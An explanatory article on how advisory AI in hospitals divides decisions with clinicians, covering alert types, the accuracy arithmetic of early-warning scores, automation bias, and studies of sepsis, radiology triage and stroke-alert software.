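# Division of labour between advisory AI and clinicians in healthcare decisions

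## What advisory AI can tell a clinician, from plain information to a call for action

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients) information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional kind, in which the program matches the patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and a clinician looks at the result and decides what to do. Advisory AI is any AI system whose output likewise goes to a clinician who makes the decision. In much of it, a statistical model that has learned from past patients' records replaces the rules that experts once wrote by hand.

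People who build, buy and study advisory AI disagree about how far its advice should go. Some want it to inform clinicians and leave judgments about urgency and action to them. Others want it to rank patients by urgency and prompt staff to act. Still others would have the software handle certain cases or tasks entirely and leave the rest to people. These positions all concern the same range of outputs, which can be illustrated with one patient.

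### One patient, seven outputs

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 70, is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation, with an infection that nobody has noticed yet. At two in the morning a nurse records five readings, none of them dramatic on its own: a breathing rate of 22, oxygen saturation of 94%, a pulse of 112, a systolic blood pressure of 108 and a temperature of 38.2°C.

The most basic output is descriptive: it reports or summarises findings and leaves the clinician to work out what to do. For example, the software might chart a patient's readings over the past day, showing her pulse rising and her blood pressure falling.

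A deterioration score goes one step further and estimates the risk that a hospital patient will soon become critically ill or die. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for each vital sign, with more points the further the sign is from normal. The woman gets two points for her breathing, two for her pulse and one each for oxygen, blood pressure and temperature, which makes seven. A nurse can add these up on paper, but machine-learning scores need a computer. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* describes a version of one such score, eCART, which combines thousands of decision trees to estimate the probability that, within eight hours, the patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or go to intensive care.

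Colour is the next step towards a call for action. Some charts for pregnant women and women who have just given birth mark a markedly abnormal reading in red and a milder one in yellow, and one red or two yellow readings count as a warning. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic where a yellow icon appears in the record when an algorithm detects severe sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection that our imaginary patient may be developing. The icon turns green once staff have completed four standard steps of early treatment. It doesn't order anyone to act, but it is close to a checklist because it changes only when those steps are finished.

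The fourth rung is urgency ranking, which orders patients or cases by how soon they need attention, whether by score, colour or place in a queue. Here the software sorts the ward's patients by risk and puts her at the top. In a queue, unlike with a bare score, moving one patient up moves another down, so ranking her too high by mistake can delay someone else's care.

The fifth rung is the prompt, a message meant to make a clinician act now. It goes to a nurse's pager or phone, whereas on the earlier rungs nothing happens unless somebody looks at a screen. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system. At four of the campuses, such alerts went to the mobile devices of nurses on the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come when a ward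 patient is getting worse.

The sixth rung adds a suggested order. *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* describes an emergency department where a rule checks for at least two signs of body-wide inflammation together with at least one failing organ. When the rule fires, the responsible clinician gets an alert with a request to confirm an infection, and a ready-made set of sepsis orders opens. This is a recommendation, meaning output that names a diagnosis to adopt or an action to take, which some studies call prescriptive output.

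At the top of the scale, the software places the order itself, and blood tests and antibiotics go ahead unless someone cancels them. That would be a bold step for sepsis, but hospitals have automated narrower decisions. Sutton and colleagues cite Heidelberg, where staff had to swap patients' usual medicines for the ones the hospital stocked and got one swap in five wrong. An algorithm could handle 91.6% of 202 such cases automatically, with no errors.

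The American Medical Association (AMA), whose codes US doctors use for billing, sorts the same range into three classes. In AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI payment*, "assistive" software detects relevant data without analysing it, "augmentative" software analyses or quantifies data, and "autonomous" software draws conclusions. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides autonomous software into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must act to carry it out. At level II, it starts the process and alerts the clinician, who has a chance to override it. At level III, it starts treatment, and the clinician must take the initiative to object. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, an AMA panel made the definitions more precise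 in May 2026 but kept the core structure.

The labels can mislead. Level I software is "autonomous" in the AMA's vocabulary, but it is still advisory AI, because nothing happens until a clinician acts. The more useful dividing line is what follows if the clinician does nothing. On the first six rungs of the ladder, inaction means that the patient goes untreated; on the seventh, it means that treatment goes ahead. (Regulators draw their lines elsewhere: the US Food and Drug Administration, as Edelson and colleagues note, counts software that alerts staff to deterioration as a medical device.)

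### Content, delivery and recipient

The ladder is convenient, but it combines three things that a designer can choose separately: the content of the output, how it is delivered, and who receives it.

The content of an AI's message can describe, rank or recommend. Its delivery ranges from passive display, which clinicians see only if they look at the screen, to the interruptive alert, which stops their work until they answer or dismiss it. The term "passive" is used loosely, and *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* also applies it to a pop-up that the user need not act on. A page to a nurse's phone falls somewhere in between, since it arrives uninvited but the nurse can leave it unanswered. The same warning could go to the bedside nurse, the doctor on call or the rapid response team. Hospitals settle this through alert routing, the rules for who receives an alert,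 when, by what channel, and what happens if nobody responds.

An advisory AI's message can combine almost any strength of advice with almost any degree of interruption. A message that states only that blood pressure has fallen to 80 can lock a doctor's screen, while a firm recommendation to start antibiotics can sit in a tab that nobody opens. In *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that can prompt staff to call in the shock team for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly fails to pump enough blood. The prompt appears on a dashboard that the team reviews when it reassesses the patient. For sepsis they describe the reverse arrangement, in which the alert is sent to the team treating the patient, with trend plots and the time within which someone should respond. Sutton and colleagues found that some systems display drug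 interaction warnings passively and others disruptively, with no agreed standard.

Confusing the three choices makes arguments about advisory AI hard to follow. Someone who says they object to AI recommendations may actually object to pop-ups. If a hospital introduces a sepsis recommendation that pages a specialist nurse and its patients then do better, the result alone doesn't show whether the recommendation, the page or the nurse caused the improvement.

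### How often an alert is right

Whatever its form, an alert can be wrong, and three measures describe how often. Suppose a ward system watches 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of those 20 for whom the software raises an alert. At 80% it catches 16 and misses four. Specificity is the share of the other 980 for whom it correctly stays silent. At 90% that is 882 patients, which leaves 98 false alerts. Staff therefore receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are right:

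16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%

This last figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It is the one that a nurse on the ward actually experiences, and it is far lower than "80% sensitive and 90% specific" would lead most people to guess. The reason is the rarity of the event. If *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [(sensitivity × *p*) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

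On a sicker ward, where 100 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same software would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts would be correct. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% on the original ward would halve the false alerts to 49 and increase the share of correct alerts to about 25%.

Real systems land in this region. Edelson and colleagues ran their six scores over 362,926 admissions. In 4.6% of these the patient died on a ward or went from a ward straight to intensive care. For each score they examined a moderate-risk and a high-risk threshold and counted an alert as right if the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. Three of the six came out as follows:

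| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% |
| NEWS, 7 | 31.5% | 98.5% | 19.1% |
| eCART, 94 | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% |
| eCART, 97 | 42.5% | 98.4% | 23.3% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 24.2% | 98.4% | 14.5% |

The woman with seven points is therefore in a group where about one in five readings came before a deterioration. For every score, the higher threshold makes alerts more reliable but misses more patients. Machine learning does not guarantee a good score. NEWS, which needs only pen and paper, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI score of its kind.

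These percentages describe single readings. The figures imply that only about 1% of readings came within a day of a deterioration, which is why most alerts are false even at a specificity of 98%. Across whole admissions, NEWS reached 5 at some point in 31.8%, and that group included 84.2% of the patients who deteriorated. Results also vary between hospitals and samples. At the same threshold of 97, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports that 14.2% of eCART's alerts were right in its retrospective data, compared with 23.3% at Yale New Haven. An alert is also counted as false if it brings a nurse in time and the patient never needs intensive care.

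A correct alert can also come too late to be of much use. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, eight for NEWS and one for the Epic index.

The more strongly an output calls for action, the higher its positive predictive value has to be, because a false alarm does more harm. If a false alarm only moves a patient up a list, a clinician wastes a glance. A false page wastes a nurse's visit, and perhaps takes time from another patient. A false order can mean a course of antibiotics for someone who did not need it.

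### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Accuracy describes the software, but the patient's outcome depends on how the clinician uses the output, and the clinician can err in two ways.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in discussing hiring software, quotes the formal definition, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. For example, the software suggests heart failure and the doctor prescribes a diuretic, although the fever and the recent operation point to infection. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no advice came. For example, the woman's score stays just under the threshold, so no page goes out, and a nurse who would otherwise have checked on her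 does not. Both forms occurred in the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

Omission is the easier of the two to overlook, because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine classes a case as normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. These conditions are common in hospitals at night.

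The opposite failure is to ignore good advice. Sometimes the clinician distrusts the system or disagrees with the guideline behind it, but often the cause is alert fatigue, a declining response to alerts after many that were false or useless. In the worked example, staff receive about six false alerts for every true one, and Sutton and colleagues report that clinicians in this position start to dismiss alerts regardless of their importance. Raising the alert threshold would reduce this fatigue, but the system would catch fewer patients and stay silent more often, and a busy nurse may take that silence for an all-clear.

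Calibrated reliance, as Sánchez (2026) calls it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, lies between the two. The clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. Sánchez proposes this as one end of a continuum, and no study has yet sorted real clinicians along it.

### From rule-based advisers to language models

The first computer advisers for doctors, built in the 1970s, ran on hand-written if-then rules. They were slow to use and rarely used outside universities, but they had already started arguments about doctors' autonomy and about who would be at fault for a bad recommendation. Decision support became routine once doctors ordered drugs by computer and the software could check each order for dose, duplication and interactions. Machine-learning models came later, and as recently as 2020 Sutton and colleagues wrote that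 they were not yet widely used. These models include risk scores such as eCART and image readers such as Viz.ai, which looks for blocked brain arteries on scans and notifies the stroke team. Since 2023 they have also included language models, which can work from clinical notes and imaging reports as well as tables of numbers. Sánchez sees current AI as different in kind from older instruments because it gives clinicians an interpretation rather than data to interpret.

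Clinicians now commonly use AI, but the main survey figures combine very different activities. In AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's more prominent figure of 81% includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey in which 89% of clinicians had used AI at work in the past year and just 20% of them had any formal training in it.

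Advice that clinicians ask for is growing fastest. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users in the study rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's co-authors work for the company. Such advice can come close to a call for action, but it doesn't interrupt clinicians, so alert fatigue is hardly a danger. Automation bias may be a greater one, because about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is less able to notice a wrong answer.

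## The case for AI that informs and leaves urgency and action to the clinician

On this view, advisory AI should only describe its findings, and the clinician should decide what they mean, how urgent they are and what to do. In Britain, Lawton, Porter and Habli argued for this in a 2025 white paper, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*. *AI in dentistry and healthcare* reports the paper's central demand as "information, not recommendations". The title refers to the risk that clinicians may reject a tool that they find burdensome or that seems to threaten their judgement. Some already feel this way. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), an intensive care doctor describes being "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and asks to see the data instead.

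### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with the claim that clinicians have information the software lacks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a sepsis alert built into its Epic records system. When a patient first arrives, many of the readings the software needs do not yet exist in digital form. One emergency physician estimated that a department following the tool would usually run three to four hours behind its own doctors. On our surgical ward, the nurse can see things that the five numbers in the record don't show, such as whether the woman looks grey and confused, or whether she had just walked back from the bathroom when her pulse was 112.

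That alone is no case against recommendations, because a clinician could take the software's advice and add what the software missed. But people often fail to do this. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a person who sees an answer tends to fixate on it and stop weighing the alternatives, so their opinion is no longer independent. Suppose a doctor and a program each misjudge one patient in ten on a yes-or-no question, for unrelated reasons. If the doctor decides first, the two disagree about 18 patients in 100, which is a reason to look again, and they share a mistake about only one. If the doctor copies the program, they never disagree and ten mistakes go through. The true gain from deciding first is smaller, because some patients are hard for everyone and real errors overlap. This argument also applies only to recommendations that arrive before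 the doctor has settled on an opinion, since later ones leave the doctor's independence intact.

Urgency raises a different problem, because any threshold for it contains a value judgement. Let *M* be the harm of a missed case and *F* the harm of a false alarm. An alert for a patient whose risk is *p* does more good than harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

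Someone who thinks a missed infection is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should set the alert threshold at a 5% risk of infection, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad should set it at 20%. Nobody can tell from patient records which of them is right, and the answer may differ between a quiet ward and a crowded one. Zhang and colleagues report that the Epic alert had a very low threshold, meant to avoid missing any sepsis, and that 87% (presumably of alerts) were false positives. The emergency physician they interviewed already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour, and someone else had decided how many more were worth accepting to catch one extra case.

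I find this step weaker than it looks.

 

When urgency is left to clinicians, each of them still applies a threshold, but it is private and unwritten. A hospital could instead choose a threshold openly and defend it.

The last step in the argument is that a doctor who must answer for a decision should make it rather than merely sign it off. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that the human nearest to a partly automated system may take the blame for failures they had little control over. US device rules similarly favour advice whose basis a clinician can review. This step depends on who bears liability now, and would be much weaker if manufacturers or hospitals carried more of it.

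Good enough trials could refute the claims about knowledge and copying, because those claims concern accuracy. The claims about values and responsibility concern authority, so a trial in which recommendations led to better decisions would not refute them.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller's alternative is "evaluative AI", which he introduces through two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces the right answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they preferred, three people chose Bluster. Miller doesn't think delaying the recommendation is enough, because the software still gives reasons only for its own answer.

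His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The software highlights the three likeliest, and the doctor picks one to examine. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then weigh the evidence for melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

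One way to calculate such evidence compares how common a finding is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding if true) ÷ P(finding if false)]

Suppose 60% of surgical patients with an infection have a temperature as high as our patient's, compared with 15% of those without one. The ratio is four, so its logarithm is positive and the fever supports infection. If 10% of patients with internal bleeding have such a fever, compared with 30% of those without it, the logarithm is negative and the fever counts against bleeding. The software can add up these logarithms, or weights, for separate findings, and the clinician can disregard any findings that seem irrelevant.

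Le, Miller and colleagues tested this method in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) with 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. The other saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The software was wrong about half the houses. When it was wrong, the group that saw the prediction chose the same price as the software 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the group that saw only the evidence. When it was right, the prediction group chose a different price 18% of the time, compared with 24% for the evidence-only group. Both groups took about the same time.

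Withholding the software's prediction prevented many bad decisions and caused a few. Based on these figures, and assuming people behaved the same way with better software, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers whenever the software was wrong less than about 24% of the time. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a diagnostic tool that was wrong more often than that, although a tool can be much less accurate for the difficult patients with whom doctors want help.

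House prices are also very different from medicine. Miller recommends the method only for infrequent decisions that have medium or high stakes and leave time to explore, and he expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation would.

### Supporting the reasoning before the decision

A related approach came partly from aviation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), on decision support for pilots, favours "forward reasoning", in which people start from the situation and use their own expertise to reach a decision. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) calls the general method process-oriented support and contrasts it with making users reason backward from a finished answer. It still allows recommendations, as long as users can easily verify them or have had help with the steps leading up to them.

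Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to sepsis. All six of their interviewees ignored the existing alert, which they found late, inaccurate and unexplained. It also offered a conclusion when the doctors wanted help deciding what to find out next. The team therefore built a prototype, SepsisLab, which plots a patient's risk over the coming hours with an uncertainty band. It lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. A doctor can click on a test, such as lactate, and preview how much the result would probably help before taking blood.

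Choosing tests this way worked well on stored records. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Accuracy was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the software selected. The evidence on clinicians is much more limited. The same six people tried the prototype on ten stored patients in sessions of about 30 minutes and liked it, but nobody measured whether they made better decisions. In simulated trauma cases, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no significant gain from information alone in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*.

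### What intensive care doctors used and rejected

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) examined how particular pieces of information enter a doctor's thinking. They followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. Then they asked 25 fellows, doctors in advanced specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis patients, using AI for three of them.

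The researchers divided the AI's output into eight "reasoning cues":

- features that the patient shared with similar past patients
- features that were unusual among them
- a risk score
- the difference in risk between treatment plans
- how often other clinicians had chosen a plan
- whether those clinicians had agreed on one plan
- the bare mention of a plan
- a recommended plan

The unusual features were useful. For one woman with low blood pressure, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag investigated the conflict and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. Her real doctors had given her more than a litre, but none of the six doctors without AI did. The list of typical features had no visible effect on any of the doctors. Several doctors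 reconsidered a plan after learning that hardly any colleagues had chosen it.

Doctors commonly rejected plans that didn't fit their reading of the patient, such as advice to withhold both fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure from two patients with low blood pressure. All six who saw a direct recommendation for another patient accepted it, but it matched what most doctors already thought. Several participants wanted to form their own impression before consulting the AI. They wanted it to confirm the guidelines for routine steps and to provide figures from comparable patients for disputed ones.

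This supports part of the position. The doctors reasoned with information and seldom adopted advice that went against their own assessment. But some of what they valued most, such as the risk attached to each treatment, is much more than description. The study also didn't test whether any cue improved decisions.

### What patients trust

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany on how patients might react to a doctor's use of AI. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in four eye consultations and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust averaged 5.28 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the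 doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output straight away or made an independent assessment first. Average trust came out as follows, against 5.17 with no AI:

| AI support | Doctor saw AI output alongside the images | Doctor judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Diagnostic | 4.87 | 5.35 |

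The penalty for diagnostic AI was clear when the doctor saw everything together, but the remaining gap was not statistically significant when the doctor judged first. Participants' comments may explain this. Many worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some wanted the AI as a separate second opinion.

These results support protecting the doctor's independence more than banning recommendations. The evidence is also modest, because the participants averaged about 25 years old, most were women, and many were part-time students, while two of the four consultations concerned diseases more common in older people. Trust also does not measure accuracy, since patients can prefer a way of working that serves them worse.

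### Whether any display is neutral

The main objection to this position is that software cannot merely inform. Someone has to choose which facts appear, in what order and in what colour, and each choice steers attention. A doctor may think of bleeding if the screen for the woman on the surgical ward puts her rising pulse beside her falling blood pressure, but infection comes to mind first if an equally accurate screen puts her temperature at the top.

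In the reasoning-cues study, every AI display for one patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those 12 did so. Of the six doctors without AI, one considered it. The groups are small enough for chance to explain part of the gap, but merely mentioning the treatment seems to have led more doctors to consider it.

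The designs that grew out of this position also steer clinicians. Miller's skin tool directs attention to three diagnoses out of seven, so a doctor may never examine the fourth. SepsisLab lists patients in green, yellow and red, which ranks them by urgency, and every change of colour needs a threshold that involves the same value judgement. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said of the existing risk score, "I just see the color". Balanced evidence can mislead too. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high.

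Defenders can reply that information steers a doctor less than a verdict does. A doctor can check a stated fact against the patient more easily than a verdict that combines many facts and weightings. A display that includes the evidence against each possibility also gives the doctor reasons to resist being steered. The house-price experiment supports this reply, since people agreed with wrong predictions much less often when they saw no verdict. Some of those who still agreed would probably have made the same mistake unaided.

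The reply answers the claim that informing and recommending are the same thing, but it doesn't show that descriptive output leaves a clinician's judgement unaffected. It also weakens the argument from values, because a hospital can inspect a declared threshold but may not notice the choice of what to put at the top of a screen. This leaves a narrower position, that clinicians should form a view before they see a verdict, the software should show evidence on both sides, and hospitals should test what a display leads people to do just as they would test a recommendation.

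Even that version works only if a clinician is already thinking about the patient. Evaluative AI needs someone with a hypothesis and the time to examine it. At two in the morning on the surgical ward, nobody suspects an infection, and a balanced display of the evidence can't help the woman until someone opens it.

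## The case for AI that ranks urgency and prompts action

People who want advisory AI to rank patients and call staff argue that a finding helps no patient if nobody looks at it. A nurse can examine only one patient at a time, and a radiologist can read only one scan at a time, so someone has to go first. On this view, software is most useful when it directs clinicians' limited attention to the patient for whom waiting is most dangerous.

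Four of the Yale New Haven campuses, for example, acted on this reasoning when their early-warning programmes sent alerts to a rapid response nurse's phone instead of leaving a score in the record. In radiology, the argument is mostly about volume. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* puts the number of chest X-rays in England at over eight million a year. Only 1.4% of those requested by primary care turn out to involve lung cancer, so the few urgent images are mixed in with a great many normal ones. Supporters of stroke software emphasise access to treatment. In NeuroNews' *Real-world study shows marked EVT uptick and reduced delays*, Gary Ford, who heads the body that evaluated one such product in England, says that it meets "a clear need", particularly for patients who first reach a hospital that cannot treat them.

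The objection that every urgency threshold contains a hidden value judgement also applies to reading scans in order of arrival. That order is a ranking too, and it assumes that a minute's delay harms every patient equally, which hardly any clinician believes.

### A queue of 20 scans

Suppose 20 scans are waiting for one radiologist, who reads them in order of arrival, taking six minutes each. The radiologist reaches the last scan after 19 × 6 = 114 minutes. If software flags that scan and moves it to the front, the radiologist reads it at once, and each of the other 19 scans waits six minutes longer.

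The total wait has not changed, because one patient gains 114 minutes and 19 patients lose six each. Reordering makes no new time. It does good only if

harm per minute of delay to the flagged patient > average harm per minute to the patients it passes

A large clot in the lung easily meets this requirement. The flag doesn't have to be right very often, as long as flagged patients are sicker on average than the patients they move ahead of.

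The outcome is worse for a sick patient whom the software misses. Say she has a clot and is fifth in line, so the radiologist would have reached her scan after 24 minutes. If four flagged scans from further back go ahead of hers, she waits 48 minutes. If she had been last, she would have waited 114 minutes with or without the software, whereas a flag would have moved her scan to the front.

An AI triage tool could realistically flag four scans in 20. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied a product for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Its maker reported a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If three of 20 scans show a clot, the software will on average flag 2.7 of them and 1.7 of the others, and miss roughly one clot in ten.

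Lowering the threshold catches more of those missed patients but also prioritises more patients without clots. In a simulation by Thompson and colleagues, the time saved for patients with clots rose as the software flagged more scans, levelled off and then fell. It reached zero when the software flagged every scan, because the queue was then in its original order.

### When a reordered list saves time

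This kind of software checks each new scan for one or a few urgent findings and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list, usually with a notification. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) describes a system that shows the radiologist only a single yes-or-no flag for the whole examination, so borderline and obvious cases look the same and the threshold between yes and no is hidden.

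*Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, a review, cites an early experiment in which reordering chest X-rays by urgency cut the time to report critical cases from 56 minutes to 11. Hospitals have had more mixed results, and Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, tried to explain why.

One study compared 11,252 scans for suspected embolism at a US academic hospital before and after it installed AI software that ranks scans by urgency. For patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during weekday working hours. At night, at weekends and on holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a change that chance could easily explain.

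The length of the queue accounts for the difference. The average scan took 6.15 minutes to read, so three radiologists could clear one about every 2.05 minutes. In working hours a new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes, which kept them busy 94% of the time and let a queue build up. Outside those hours one arrived every 3.19 minutes, so the radiologists were busy only 64% of the time and a flagged scan had few others to overtake. The team's model predicted both results fairly well. It also predicted that a fourth radiologist in the daytime would remove almost all of the software's advantage, because hardly any scans would be waiting.

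One weakness of the study is that the researchers had to drop about a third of the original scans because the records showed the report was finished before the scan. Still, the study's explanation fits earlier findings, which ranged from no significant gain to a saving of 12 minutes. It also means that the reordered scan list helped least at night, when an unwatched ward patient most needs an alert.

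An AI flag should matter most when nobody is looking for the problem. Some patients have a clot that shows up on a scan ordered for another reason, such as checking on a cancer, and that scan may wait in the routine queue for days. In one study that Thompson and colleagues cite, the median reporting time for these patients fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Another study of the same problem found no significant change.

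Faster reading may also make no difference to the patient. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays requested by UK primary care. The AI was available throughout, but suspicious images moved up the list only on randomly chosen days. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34.

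The later steps were no faster. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The 558 people who had lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, not a significant difference. Thirteen hours is about 1% of the wait for a diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder chest X-rays in this setting. The result seriously weakens the argument from volume, since its supporters had recommended reordering for exactly this kind of overloaded service.

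### Alerting the stroke team

Stroke is better suited to this kind of AI. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often pull it out through a thin tube, usually inserted at the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works less well the longer it is delayed. It also needs several teams at once, so a message that reaches all of them can save time even if no scan is waiting in a queue.

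Viz LVO is the best-known product. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* calls it a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool", meaning it alerts the team while the usual reading of the scan continues. The compressed images it shows on a phone are not meant for diagnosis.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested Viz.ai's software at four stroke centres around Houston. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital gets the software but each starts on a different date. Comparing hospitals that already have the software with those that don't yet helps to separate its effect from general improvement over time. The order was random, except that the researchers put the academic hospital last to give it time to prepare.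 After a scan, the software took less than five minutes on average to process the images and send the result to the team's phones, where staff could also view the scan and message each other.

Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, from a median of 100 minutes beforehand. After 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the software in use were living independently, compared with 32% of those treated without it, but chance could explain the difference in a trial of this size. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. The researchers had no clear explanation for this, and 11 minutes seems far too little to account for it.

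The trial is good evidence that the whole package speeds up treatment. It is weaker evidence for the alert itself, because the alert, the phone images and the group messaging were introduced together, and staff knew that colleagues could now see how quickly they responded. The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so its results don't show how many alerts were false or what consequences they had.

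Most later studies found that treatment gets faster. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients and found that the time from arrival to procedure fell by about half a standard deviation. But Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that much of the earlier research compared one hospital before and after it adopted the AI, while hospitals were working to shorten this interval anyway.

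The largest comparison comes from England, where Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues followed 26 hospitals that adopted Brainomix 360 Stroke, which analyses brain scans and lets hospitals share them (*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*). NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that thrombectomy rates at these hospitals doubled, from 2.3% of stroke patients to 4.6%. Rates at England's other hospitals also rose, from 1.6% to 2.6%, and by the end 69% of those hospitals had stroke AI too. The extra increase at the 26 hospitals was statistically significant but much smaller than a doubling.

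For patients who needed a transfer, the median stay at the first hospital was 128 minutes when doctors used the software and 192 when they did not. However, patients whose doctors used it had more severe strokes and had been in better health beforehand, which would make them stronger candidates for thrombectomy in any case. The researchers, four of whom worked for the manufacturer, adjusted for these differences as far as their data allowed.

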